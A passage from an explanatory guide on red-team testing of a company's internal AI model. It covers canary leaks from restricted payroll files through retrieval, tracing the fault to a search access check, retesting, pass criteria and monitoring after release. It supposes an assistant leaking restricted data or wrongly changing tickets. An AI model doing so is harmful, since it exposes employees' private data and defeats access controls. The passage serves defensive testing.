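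If the testers allowed 50 attempts at each action next time, the rates in the last two rows could rise even if the assistant hadn't changed. A new judge could also change the rates, so if Larkfield replaces the judge, it should have the new one rescore the old answers.

### Finding the cause, fixing it and retesting

Suppose the assistant reveals a canary from the payroll folder in 4 of the 200 fixed retrieval tests. It scores 98 per cent but still fails, because the plan has a hard gate for restricted files. The testers find in the saved text that the search gave the model the payroll file in 30 of the tests. In 26 of those 30, the model did not reveal the canary.

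The testers would have misdiagnosed the fault if they had read only the four bad answers. A developer might have added a line about salaries to the system prompt, and the disclosures might have stopped, but the search would still have passed payroll data to the model when handling technicians' queries. OWASP AI Exchange counts this as a failure even if the model declines to use what it receives. It also notes that many retrieval failures come from configuration, which prompts alone will not reveal.

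Larkfield fixes the access check in the search. The testers first query the search directly from a technician's account, then rerun all 200 cases, since the fix may have exposed or hidden other files. They repeat the ordinary questions to check that technicians can still access the repair manuals. They also write new requests for payroll data, because the developers have now seen the old ones.

Deciding whether a test has failed sometimes takes judgement. OWASP AI Exchange counts a test as failed if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is, and a team may take into account an alert that lets somebody respond in time. An alert might be enough when the assistant wrongly changes a ticket's status, because an employee can change it back, but it would do little about an email that has already been sent. OWASP AI Exchange also warns against dismissing a severe outcome because it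 was rare in the test.

### After a pass

A pass shows that one version of the assistant, with a particular set of files and permissions, met the chosen pass marks on the cases tested. It gives little evidence about attacks nobody tried or harms nobody listed. Some risk always remains, and IMDA's framework leaves the organisation to decide whether to accept it. At Larkfield, a named manager should make that decision after reading the remaining failures as well as the percentages.

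The company could start with ten employees and keep automatic sending off. These employees' requests will differ from the ones the testers wrote, and each surprising failure can become a new test case. IMDA recommends continued monitoring because the model and its users can change after release. It suggests running a small set of tests on a schedule, adding cases when users report problems, and repeating the original tests after a significant change.

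Larkfield's logs would record warning signs before any harm occurred. For example, a rise in blocked tool calls might mean that somebody is attacking the assistant or that an update has made it more likely to attempt calls it shouldn't make. But monitoring cannot replace testing before release, because some harm is irreversible by the time anybody notices it, and monitoring can miss a leak that looks like normal use.

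Some of the figures will be hard to interpret. If employees correct fewer of the assistant's drafts each month, the drafts may be improving, or the employees may have stopped reading them. Larkfield could find out by checking 50 sent emails against the tickets.
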